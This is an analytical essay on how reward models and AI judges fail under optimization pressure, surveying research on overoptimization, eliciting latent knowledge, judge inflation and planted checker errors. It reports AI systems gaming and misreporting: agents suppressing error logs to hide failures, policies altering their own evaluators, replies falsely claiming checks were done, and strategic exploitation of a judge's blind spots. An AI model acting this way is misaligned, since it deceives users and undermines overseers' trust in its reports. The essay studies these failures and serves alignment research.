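The overestimate gets much worse if some estimates are noisier than others. In one of the entry's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five more are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Picking the action with the highest estimate leads to a bad action about nine times in ten, because the precise estimates rarely exceed $15 and the noisy ones often do.

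If the judge makes larger errors about unfamiliar replies, those replies are like the five bad actions. A policy trained for high U will then move towards them, even if the judge underrates as many of them as it overrates. Yudkowsky stresses that this requires no ill will. His imagined genie is looking for very large values of U, which are unusually common where U exceeds V. He expects the problem to grow as AI systems become more powerful, because a wider search finds smaller flaws.

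A value judge has a particular reason to be weak on outputs unlike those it knows. It learned what concern looks like from letters, advice columns and forum posts written by people who were not trying to get a high score from a language model. It could therefore agree with people about every reply that people write and still have learned the wrong rule. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure model insufficiency.

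One possible remedy is a judge that treats its scores as provisional and improves them as it learns more. Yudkowsky replies that such a system only gets closer to the target its developers specified, and any gap between that target and V remains. For example, if the developers train the judge to predict which reply human raters would prefer, a more capable judge will predict those preferences more accurately, including the raters' preference for flattery.

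Another remedy is for the judge to lower its score when it is uncertain. This works if the judge is uncertain about the outputs it would otherwise score too highly, but a search for high scores would settle on outputs where it is confident and wrong. Yudkowsky discusses the same idea for an AI's uncertainty about its own goal, and warns that an AI cautious enough to rule out every such case might not act at all.

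According to the entry, nobody had convincingly worked out when the curse applies, except Garrabrant for the normally distributed case described earlier. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* later found that, for an independent error, the answer depends on the error's tail. Yudkowsky finds a hint in the example of an AI that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, so the best outcome gets an above-average score. But the highest score goes to vast numbers of molecular smiley faces with no happiness at all. A value judge could likewise give excellent replies high marks while giving even higher marks to something worthless.

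### How a good correlation fails at the top

To put numbers on Garrabrant's cloud of points inside a circle, let U and V each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. We then remove every output for which U² + V² is more than 16. This removes only about three outputs in a thousand, so a survey of ordinary outputs would still show a correlation of about 0.8.

| Judge score U | Outputs scoring at least this | Average V without the circle | Average V with the circle |
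|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 in 50 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 2,000 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 200,000 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.8 | 1 in 70 million | 3.04 | 1.08 |
| 4.0 | the limit | 3.20 | 0 |

The average true value peaks at a score of about 2.9 and then falls. A developer who tests a few hundred outputs will see almost none that score higher than that. The circle represents a limit on what a reply can be. For example, a reply about the loan has limited room, so past some point each added sentence of reassurance replaces a sentence of advice.

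Reaching the bottom of that table takes an enormous number of samples. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a smaller example in which the judge fails much sooner. A policy can give three answers to a prompt. Each has an acceptability (the probability that it is acceptable to the user) and a score for an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward. The judge's reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the irrelevant feature's score.

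| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before any training, the average acceptability is 0.743. The reward's correlation with acceptability is 0.88, so the judge looks good. Training with a KL penalty of price β, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A lower β means more pressure. Gans shows that as β approaches zero, the policy gives the third answer every time and acceptability falls to 0.4. The values in between are easy to calculate:

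| KL price β | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Moderate pressure helps because it mainly shifts probability from the second answer to the first. Under stronger pressure, the third answer takes over, and acceptability drops by more than half while the reward rises only from 0.613 to 0.640. Best-of-n has the same weakness, since a batch of 100 samples contains the third answer 87% of the time and the judge picks it whenever it appears.

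The collapse in this example depends on the exact weight given to acceptability, though. If the weight were 0.62 instead of 0.6, the first answer would earn the highest reward, and no amount of pressure would cause a collapse. Optimists can generalize this to any judge whose error is never larger than ε on any output. However strong the optimization, the highest-scoring output is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, since the judge can underrate the best by at most ε and overrate the winner by at most ε.

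The dispute is therefore about the words "on any output". Tests measure the judge's average error on whatever outputs the testers collected, but pessimists claim that the error is much larger on the outputs a policy will produce when optimized against the judge.

### What experiments have found

The classic evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They needed the true value of far more outputs than they could afford to have people rate, so they defined true value as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold judge. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

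Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it curves back down. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. Its predictions held, which is better evidence than a curve fitted to known results.

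Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores declined less. More training data also helped once a reward model had about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that more powerful systems will find more errors, but it is weak because it comes from only two policies, both tiny by current standards.

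Gao and colleagues matched parts of their curves to the four forms of Goodhart's law. The reward model's score rose faster than the gold score from the start, and they attributed this difference to regressional failure. They expected causal failure to look similar. They attributed the later decline, the b term, mostly to extremal failure, because optimization had moved the outputs away from those in the reward model's training data. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller b because they are more robust. They expected no adversarial failure, since their models were too weak to produce it.

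The mapping is plausible, but it is an interpretation, because the experiment didn't vary how unfamiliar the outputs were while holding everything else fixed. The gold judge also had the same GPT-3 architecture as the models it was used to check, and the gold score would not reveal any weakness they shared.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found them in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, as the extremal account predicts. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

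Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold judge, with 70 billion parameters, and asked how much pressure a given amount of training data can support. In their model, the gain in true value is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true value, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further pressure can't raise this limit and may do harm. In their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. This is very slow growth. Ignoring p and the constants, doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion.

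The theory assumes that the value of one answer carries no information about the value of another. If judges understand values, this assumption should be false, because understanding should let a judge apply what it learned from one answer to the next. Nothing prevented the reward models in the experiments from generalizing in this way, yet their results still followed the predicted curve. But the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and a plain log M fitted the smallest one almost as well. The result may not carry over to a strong language model that learned about values from general reading.

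More data would help most if it covered the outputs the judge scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that errors on these outputs cause most of the harm, at least for training methods that achieve the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. Gans's example illustrates this. At β = 0.01, average acceptability is 0.784. If the judge overrates the second answer by a further 0.1, acceptability falls only to 0.782. If the judge instead lowers its reward for the third answer by 0.1, acceptability rises to 0.900. The paper proposes collecting examples from the high-scoring range and having a language model turn them into a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics were effective for training in the paper's experiments, although a rubric can still omit something that matters.

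None of these experiments used a judge of moral value. *Constitutional AI* (2022) comes closer, because Anthropic trained a model using a language model's verdicts on which of two replies was less harmful. When trained this way for too long, the model became too harsh towards people who made harmful requests. It also sometimes added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful answers. Such a phrase might comfort someone in distress, but a judge that compares only two replies at a time cannot detect how often the phrase appears across replies.

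Anthropic then rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive replies. The model's behavior seemed to improve, though the paper reports this only as a qualitative impression. If so, the judge could probably detect at least some of these faults once its instructions mentioned them, which suggests that it didn't lack the relevant values.

### Whether understanding extends to unfamiliar cases

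Unfamiliar text can raise a familiar moral question. Few people would write a reply with forty warnings, but anyone who knows what warnings are for can see what is wrong with it. If a judge has learned the reasons behind people's verdicts, it can apply them to replies that nobody has written before. Human writing also covers unusual cases, in fables about wishes, philosophers' thought experiments and court rulings on bizarre facts, and a current language model's training data very likely includes discussion of Yudkowsky's genie.

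A commenter on the Arbital entry suspects that an AI optimizing a friend's values instead of one's own would be fairly safe, because friends have learned to recognize much the same things and differ only in how important they find them. If that is right, the main danger is that an optimizer can fake the features by which a judge recognizes kindness or honesty, rather than that the judge's values differ slightly from ours. Researchers can similarly alter an image until a network mistakes it for something else. This argument partly supports the optimists, but it also means that better values alone would not fix the judge.

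The danger also depends on which outputs are possible. In Breakout, an Atari game about breaking bricks with a ball, no strategy combines a very high score with terrible play, so an AI trained to maximize its score becomes very good at the game. This happens even though the score doesn't quite match what players care about. Bricks at the back are worth more points, so the AI tends to hit them first, while a person might rather finish the round quickly.

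CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, does have such a strategy. OpenAI trained an AI on the game's score, and the AI drove in circles to collect the same three power-ups repeatedly, crashing and catching fire without ever finishing the race. Both games are tiny compared with the real world, so a small domain isn't necessarily safe, but people have a better chance of checking everything in it. If a judge only chooses among ten replies, people can read them all beforehand and make sure that none is a disaster, which they can't do when the judge is used to train a policy that may write anything.

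When a judge overrates a strange output, it may have the wrong values, or have the right ones but fail to apply them to unfamiliar text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could collect an optimized policy's outputs that the judge overrated and write a plain description of each, for example that the reply contains forty warnings and the one that matters is the thirty-first. The same judge would then score the descriptions. If its scores fell to roughly what people would give, the judge has the right values but failed to apply them to the original output. If the scores stayed high, it lacks the relevant values. The researchers would also need to describe good replies in the same neutral tone, because otherwise the judge could take any description as a hint that something was wrong.

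Comparing the judge's performance on optimized and unoptimized strange outputs would help test this view. If a judge handles eccentric replies by human writers well but fails on equally unusual replies from an optimized policy, unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. More likely, the policy has learned to exploit errors in the judge.

Retraining the judge on newly labeled outputs would also test this view. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the optimization into k rounds and retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs in each round. If a and b stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than without retraining, while the regressional part of the error is unaffected. A judge that fails only on unfamiliar outputs should improve in this way as people label more of them. If the policy finds a new trick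 after every round, and the tricks do as much damage as before, labeling the latest outputs is not enough to make the judge robust.

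## The view that the judge lacks facts rather than values

Scoring plain descriptions of a policy's outputs tests the judge's values only if the descriptions are true. It is easy to count the warnings in a reply, but harder to check whether the policy read the loan agreement it claims to have read. Even a judge with perfect values can score only the evidence that reaches it, so a policy can raise U by making the evidence look better without changing the outcome. On this view, the main danger is causal failure, and improving the judge's understanding of values does little to prevent it.

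### From action to score

Suppose the user wants more than advice. She gives the policy access to her e-mail and to public records, and asks it to find out whether the restaurant is a safe place for her savings and to arrange the loan if it is. The score then comes at the end of a chain:

action → outcome → evidence → score

V is the value of the outcome, and U is the score the judge gives after reading evidence about that outcome. Raising U would raise V if good evidence could come only from a good outcome, but the policy writes the report that the judge reads, so it can change the evidence without changing the outcome.

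Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal failure, which occur at different points on this chain. Intermediary intervention changes something between the goal and the measure, in this case the evidence. If the policy always reports that the lease is sound, the report no longer depends on the lease, and U becomes independent of V. The savings may be no less safe than before, but their safety no longer affects the score.

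Metric manipulation means setting the score directly, as when a teacher changes her pupils' grades. Gupta and Joshi list studies in which policies with write access to their own evaluators learned to alter them.

Shared-cause intervention acts on something that produces both the good outcome and the good evidence. Careful work, for example, makes the loan safer and the report fuller. Let the outcome be V = C + a and the evidence be U = C + b, where C is care, with a variance of 4, and a and b are unrelated influences with a variance of 1 each. The correlation between U and V is then 0.8. If training makes every reply as careful as possible, C stops varying and the correlation drops to zero. The user is better off, but further training rewards only b. GRPO's updates would stay just as strong, since it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

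*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the intermediary case mathematically. Its evaluator has the right values but sees only part of what happened, and scores each result by its expected value given what the evaluator believes. The policy sees everything. The paper compares a policy that is best according to this feedback, but not truly best, with a truly best policy that the feedback ranks lower. If what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, the favored policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy raises its score and makes the evaluator overestimate it more. In overjustification, it gives up real value and makes the evaluator underestimate it less.

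In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and an evaluator with correct values reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a silent log may mean a hidden failure or an installation that the agent never attempted. Using invented values, not trying is worth 0, a failure shown in the log is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because the user goes on relying on software that isn't there. An evaluator who thinks that a fraction p of silent logs hide a failure scores a silent log −10p. Hiding a failure therefore scores better than showing it whenever p is below 0.5, although hiding always leaves the user worse off. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on their version of this example, the agents switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the theory predicted.

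### Choosing outputs and producing them

Garrabrant found no good AI example of causal failure in 2017 because, he said, most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* he describes a developer picking the algorithm that did best on some test inputs, which is safe because picking an algorithm doesn't change how well it performs. *Selection vs Control*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski, argues more generally for splitting "optimization" into two concepts along these lines.

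Best-of-n resembles this safe case, but training changes the policy, and an agent's actions also change the world. An agent that has learned to suppress error messages seems to be the example Garrabrant lacked. He proposed checking that the measure causes the goal before acting on the measure, but a training update includes no such check.

Causal failure should disappear under pure sampling, so a developer can test for it by comparing the true value V of trained outputs and best-of-n outputs that have the same judge score U. If the trained outputs have lower V, training has probably raised the score in a way that selection couldn't. Matching the outputs on KL divergence instead wouldn't work, because training and best-of-n need very different amounts of it to reach the same score.

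Even a clear difference would be ambiguous, though, because training can reach outputs so rare under the starting policy that no feasible number of samples would include one. The judge may fail on these outputs because they are unfamiliar, which would be extremal failure.

The test is harder still to apply when the selected output is itself persuasion. Suppose that one reply in 100 from the starting policy falsely claims to have checked the lease, and that the judge ranks such replies above all others. A batch of 100 replies then has a 63% chance of containing at least one, which the judge will pick. The developer has only selected among samples, but the false evidence was already in the reply. By Garrabrant's criterion this failure is not causal, because it survives pure sampling. Yet giving the judge a way to check the lease would prevent the failure, while improving its values would not.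 The test can therefore show what training adds to the persuasion, but it can't rule out false evidence as a cause of a failure under best-of-n.

### The diamond and the camera

The fullest statement of the view is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The evaluators clearly want the diamond to stay where it is, but they can't tell whether it has.

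The authors favor adding more cameras, which would help. But a sufficiently complex plan might fool all the cameras at once, and the authors don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

They would rather ask the AI. A model that correctly predicts misleading footage must somehow represent the tampering, so the system already contains the missing fact. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully in harder cases.

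But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. They give the same answers except where the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the people who label the training cases make any mistakes, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

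Most of the document proposes ways to separate a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge from one that simulates a person, and describes how each could fail. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the footage truthfully, so that a reporter simulating an ordinary observer would answer wrongly. But the reporter could simulate a more thorough observer instead. AI assistants could teach people to recognize more kinds of tampering, but the vault's AI might still learn facts more efficiently than people and their assistants can discover and explain them, and exploit a fact they missed. Penalizing reporters that use a lot of computation seemed more promising, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work. However, this works only if simulating a person takes enough computation, which is not guaranteed.

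A language-model judge has the same problem. When it questions a policy, the policy may have learned to give whatever answer the judge would have reached anyway, rather than report what it knows. A better understanding of values wouldn't help in the vault example, because everyone already agrees that the diamond should stay in the vault. Knowing more about cameras and how their footage can be faked would help, but only while the judge can keep up with what the policy knows.

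Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case. They reject a method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it would fail, so their argument shows that asking could fail, not that it usually will. They found it plausible at first sight that even the obvious approach would work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers some support for this. Researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could usually still recover the right answer. But the researchers had introduced these errors themselves, and no training process was rewarding the models for hiding what they knew. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, telling it each time how strong the oversight is,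 and then asking it in use for the behavior that an ideal evaluator would reward.

### Answers that became more convincing

In the vault, the evaluators have no way of learning the truth. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies a judge that could have worked it out. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and then judged them itself, without an answer key. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and ran this process for two rounds. He also checked whether each answer exactly matched the known one, but hid this check from both the policy and the judge. He suppressed the policy's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that the judge would see many wrong answers.

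On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. Rewarding the model for matching the known answer, with the same data and training method, produced no such inflation, so the judge's verdicts were the cause. The accepted wrong answers were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, and they became shorter on average, which rules out padding as the reason the judge accepted them.

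These answers fooled other judges too. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of Zhou's three runs.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Training against the three-judge panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14B judge that had played no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

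According to Zhou, a judge that looks at a finished answer scores how plausible it is, not whether it is correct. The best evidence comes from changing the order of the judge's work. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the solution and reject if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison and could accept only a match, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A stricter version, which hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when used as the training reward. This prevented the reward inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

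This supports a broader version of the view than the vault does. The judge had the facts it needed, since Qwen3-4B can solve 93% of these problems on its own. It relied on the policy's evidence when it could have produced better evidence itself.

Zhou also ran something close to the selection test. A smaller Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and the same model picked the one it rated highest, with no training. When one program was kept at random, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap was 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Convincing wrong programs were therefore common before any training, and most of this failure isn't causal by Garrabrant's criterion. In the mathematics runs, training did add to the failure. A judge that Zhou had frozen before training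 accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers at the start and 89% after a round of self-play, though the number of wrong answers had hardly changed.

How far this extends depends partly on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

so it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after self-play was only 0.09. The failure isn't inevitable even at low accuracy, since two of five runs with a Gemma policy showed no inflation. The remedy may also owe something to extra computation. In the Gemma runs the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048.

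These findings all concern correctness, in models much weaker than today's best, and applying them to moral value is an inference. A judge that accepts tidy arithmetic without checking it may well accept a warm and orderly reply about the loan without checking whether the advice is sound. The remedy, having the judge solve the problem first, is harder to transfer. A judge could write its own advice before reading the policy's, but two good replies can differ in nearly every sentence, so a mismatch would prove little. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work. Solving first also helps only a judge that can solve the problem. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 0.38 to 0.23 but increased it for a 1.7B judge from 0.59 to 0.64.

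### What a judge can find out for itself

Optimists can reply that a knowledgeable judge doesn't have to accept the policy's claims without evidence. It can request the lease, search the public records, run the program, or give no credit for unsupported claims. Understanding values also helps the judge get the facts, because a judge that understands why the lease should matter to a lender can recognize that it needs to see it. Zhou remarks that judges with tools extend the principle behind his remedy, though he didn't test any.

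Tools help most when the policy can't control what they return. A statement that comes straight from the bank is better evidence than a copy pasted into the policy's report, and a test run on a machine the policy can't reach is better than a log the policy wrote. A judge that does its own searches can also discover what a truthful report left out, such as the friend's previous bankruptcy. But no tool can show at the time of scoring whether the user will have her savings back in two years. The judge has to forecast that, and the policy can still influence the evidence behind the forecast.

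Doubt takes less effort than investigation, but the right amount is hard to judge. In the installation example, an evaluator who suspects that more than half of silent logs hide a failure removes the agent's incentive to hide one. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which a successful installation leaves a silent log by default. An evaluator who is too suspicious reads this silence as work left undone, and the agent learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's. A value judge that demanded proof of everything might likewise get replies with so much documentation that the advice is hard to find.

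How much a judge should doubt what it sees depends on how often the policy hides things, which changes during training. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would be right about it on average, even without seeing anything it did. They call this case unrealistic. It would also be of little use to GRPO, because a judge that sees nothing must give every reply to a prompt the same score.

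They also tried changing the learning algorithm to correct for the evaluator's blind spots, by giving it what the evaluator would believe in each situation. This produced the best policy in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth setting, the evaluator's choices were compatible with several sets of values, and more feedback of the same kind could not have shown which set the evaluator held.

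Another option they mention is to combine quick evaluations with a few thorough ones that uncover everything. Suppose a false claim to have checked the lease raises a reply's score from 7 to 9, and an investigation that exposes the claim lowers it to 1. If investigators catch a fraction q of such claims, lying scores 9 − 8q on average, so they must catch more than a quarter for honesty to score higher, which is a lot of investigating for a training run with millions of replies. Lowering the score for proven lies to −91 would reduce that fraction to 2%, without allowing the enormous positive scores that make heavy-tailed errors dangerous. Both figures assume that the policy can't tell which replies the investigators will check.

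## The view that the policy comes to work against the judge

A policy that can tell which replies investigators will check can lie in the others without being caught. It could come to do this in two ways. First, if investigators rarely look into loans under a thousand dollars, lies about those loans keep their high scores and training reinforces them, even if the policy has no concept of an investigator. Second, the policy could have a goal that honest advice wouldn't achieve, and use what it has learned about the investigators to work out when a lie is safe.

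Researchers use the word "adversarial" for both blind and strategic exploitation of the judge. In blind exploitation, the policy happens to write something that triggers an error in the judge, and training reinforces whatever triggered it. In strategic exploitation, the policy has a goal of its own and some model of the judge, and it uses the judge to pursue that goal. The resulting replies may look identical. But blind exploitation can spread only what the policy has already happened to write, while a strategic policy can use an error as soon as it learns of one. A strategic policy can also behave well until the judge no longer matters.

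### Four kinds of adversarial failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failure into four subtypes. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal and chooses its behavior knowing that someone will later select on the score. In Campbell's law, the agent adopts its own measure, which exploits errors in the judge's measure. The name comes from a social scientist's warning that people corrupt the indicators used to judge them.

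The other two are cobra effects. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Here the developer's incentive adds the judge's score to the agent's existing goals. In a normal cobra effect, the agent then raises the score through a cause the developer overlooked. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent optimizes the score so strongly that regressional or extremal failure follows.

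Campbell's law is the least intuitive of the four. It is the model from the first section, in which the agent ranks outputs by W · X, its own goal multiplied by the judge's error. Suppose the advice policy wants to keep the user in conversation, so that W is +1 for a reply that leaves her undecided and −1 for one that settles her question. It can write four kinds of reply, all with a true value of 5:

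| Reply | W | Judge's error X | W · X | Judge score U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, overrated | +1 | +2 | +2 | 7 |
| Undecided, underrated | +1 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Settled, overrated | −1 | +2 | −2 | 7 |
| Settled, underrated | −1 | −2 | +2 | 3 |

The policy writes only the first and last kinds of reply, which have the highest W · X. Half of its replies leave the user undecided and half settle her question, so they show no slant overall. The judge then keeps only the replies that score at least 6, all of which leave her undecided. If the policy had written all four kinds equally often, the judge would have kept an even mixture of the two.

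The effect is also strong with continuous values. If V, X and W are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between W and W · X is zero over all outputs and 0.87 among the 8% that score above 2. Halving the judge's errors lowers the correlation among the top 8% only to 0.68. The correlation over all outputs is zero only if the judge's errors average zero, although Manheim and Garrabrant state the result for normal errors in general. If the judge were too generous on average, W and W · X would also be correlated over all outputs.

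This view assumes that the policy knows where the judge is wrong. That is a strong assumption, because even the developers presumably don't know this, or they would have corrected the judge. A policy that exploits the judge's errors blindly doesn't need to know where they are.

### How training finds an error by accident

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker and watched what training did with them. Their models learned to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could follow true accuracy throughout. The training method was a close relative of GRPO. These are the accuracies of the trained models on new problems:

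| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Models trained with the "Certainly" error opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once every answer passed, training could no longer improve their accuracy. Models trained with the "python" error learned to write text resembling computer code, followed by an invented result. In both cases the checker rewarded a single word, but training reinforced the whole way of answering that came with it.

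To predict which errors do most damage, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A* over all answers containing t

where A* is the advantage an answer would have if the checker were perfect. C(t) is positive if answers containing the trigger are correct more often than their siblings. The researchers planted dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Four of them show the pattern. A perfect checker brings accuracy on this task to about 0.9.

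| Planted phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases correlated with correct answers spread along with them, and accuracy levels off too early. A phrase correlated with wrong answers ruins the model if it is common at the start, but tends to die out before spreading if it is rare.

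Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a drop in accuracy that follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them, and a product seems too simple to explain the results for the four phrases. The product is only twice as large for "reason step by" as for "let me verify", yet one phrase destroyed the model and the other did no visible harm. A small difference in how the policy writes before training can apparently decide the outcome.

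An error that rewards the policy only some of the time may also go unexploited. When the "python" error fired only half the time, accuracy rose almost as it did with a perfect checker, probably because of how the average rewards compared. Fake code earned 0.5 on average. Honest arithmetic earned less than that at first, since the untrained models got only about a fifth of the sums right, but it earned more once accuracy passed one half. When the error fired 80% of the time, honest arithmetic had a much smaller advantage, and the Qwen model began to collapse before recovering to a mediocre level. When the error always fired, honest arithmetic could never earn more than fake code. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at half the time to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because the definition uses a perfect checker and so doesn't depend on how often the error fires.

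If this carries over to value judges, a policy is most likely to exploit a judge's errors where good replies are hard to write. In a related result, Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to alter their own evaluator learned to do so most readily when they had few legitimate ways to earn a reward.

None of this requires the policy to know that it is being graded. In another run, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo kept to English but learned to write in a way that the language detector misclassified. Trial and error is enough to explain both results. A version of Qwen trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not affect it. A strategic policy that knew of the error could have exploited it without first writing the word by chance.

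Normal and non-causal cobra effects both require an agent with a goal, and there is no sign that these small models had one. Without a goal, the keyword errors are causal Goodhart, though they resemble a normal cobra effect because the keyword is an overlooked cause of the score. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that passed any answer close enough to the right one. The near misses it passed resemble a non-causal cobra effect but are probably extremal Goodhart.

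The near misses also show that the initial error rate is a poor guide to the damage wrong verdicts do. Passing near misses on only one side of the right answer means fewer wrong verdicts at first than passing them on both sides, but it did more damage, apparently because it taught the model to aim too high or too low.

Using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. To prevent the "python" collapse, the researchers had to use it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. Nobody has a perfect checker of moral value, and the nearest thing, a careful human panel, could hardly grade half the steps in a training run.

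### Empty answers that pass

Real judges have errors like these without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which large language models that were supposed to check for correctness approved near-empty answers containing no solution. The average rate of wrong approvals was 81% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 67% for a Qwen model with 72 billion, 15% for GPT-4o, and 6% for o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. All four models date from 2024. Across the study, larger judges were not reliably safer.

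Training also led policies to produce outputs that triggered these errors. In one experiment, 94% of a policy's outputs came to consist of the same opening words with nothing useful after them. In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, within about 170 steps.

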